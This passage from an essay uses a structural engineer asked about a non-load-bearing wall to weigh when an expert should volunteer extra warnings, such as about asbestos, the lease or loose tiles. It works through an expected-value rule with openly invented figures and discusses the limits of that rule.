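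For the asbestos, suppose p is 10%, the owner would pay £5,000 to avoid the exposure, and there is an 80% chance that the owner hasn't thought of it. The warning is then worth 0.1 × £5,000 × 0.8, or £400. If a sentence costs the owner £2, counting both their time and the attention it takes from other warnings, the engineer should clearly mention asbestos. The same calculation, with equally invented figures, gives these values for other risks:

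| Risk | Chance | Harm | Chance the owner doesn't know | Value of mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lease forbids the work | 70% | £8,000 | 20% | £1,120 |
| The plaster contains asbestos | 10% | £5,000 | 80% | £400 |
| A loose tile kills someone | 1 in 10,000 | £2,000,000 | 90% | £180 |
| There is dust everywhere | 100% | £50 | 2% | £1 |
| The work scuffs the paint next door | 30% | £20 | 10% | £0.60 |

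The rule gives sensible results here. It leaves out the dust, which is certain but nearly everyone expects, and includes the tiles even though they have nothing to do with the question. It ranks the lease first, although the engineer probably has no legal duty to mention it. An engineer can say "Check that your landlord agrees" without having read the lease.

The rule is less helpful when there are many risks. If 40 hazards were each worth £3, they would all pass, but nobody would take in 40 warnings. Each warning competes with the others for attention, so the burden of adding one depends on how many there are. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) makes a similar objection to cost-benefit analysis of disclosure laws, arguing that even sophisticated regulators can't solve the accumulation problem this way. An engineer has an easier job than a regulator because they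 can see their whole answer at once, start with the most valuable warning and stop early. But they don't know what the electrician and the kitchen fitter have already told the owner.

### What the engineer would need to know

The engineer also has to guess at most of the other figures. The harm from asbestos depends on who does the work. A warning may be worth almost nothing if the owner has hired a contractor who always tests old plaster, but £5,000 may be too low if the owner plans to break up the plaster with a sledgehammer on Saturday.

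Estimating what the asker already knows is even harder, though for grave risks it may not matter much. Suppose 95% of walls in an area contain asbestos and only one builder in a thousand doesn't know this. By the same rule, warning a builder is worth 0.95 × £5,000 × 0.001, or £4.75, which is still more than £2. But an engineer who repeats the warning to the same builder at every wall is behaving like the prescribing software, and the builder may soon ignore the engineer's other warnings too.

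The answer can also change what the asker believes. An owner who had vaguely planned to test the plaster may drop the idea after hearing "yes". The engineer should therefore estimate the chance that the owner will be unaware of the risk after hearing the answer, not before. For a wary owner, a bare "yes" raises that chance, while "I looked only at the load" helps keep it low.

The rule fails completely when the engineer hasn't thought of a risk, because they have no figure for p. A stated limit still helps. An engineer who knew nothing about this plaster could say, "Yes, it carries no load, which is all I checked. Have the plaster tested for asbestos before anyone breaks it, and make sure your landlord agrees. You've also got loose tiles over the front door." That takes about 15 seconds to say. If the wall also contains a gas pipe that the engineer never considered, "which is all I checked"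 is the only part of the answer that protects the owner from that risk.
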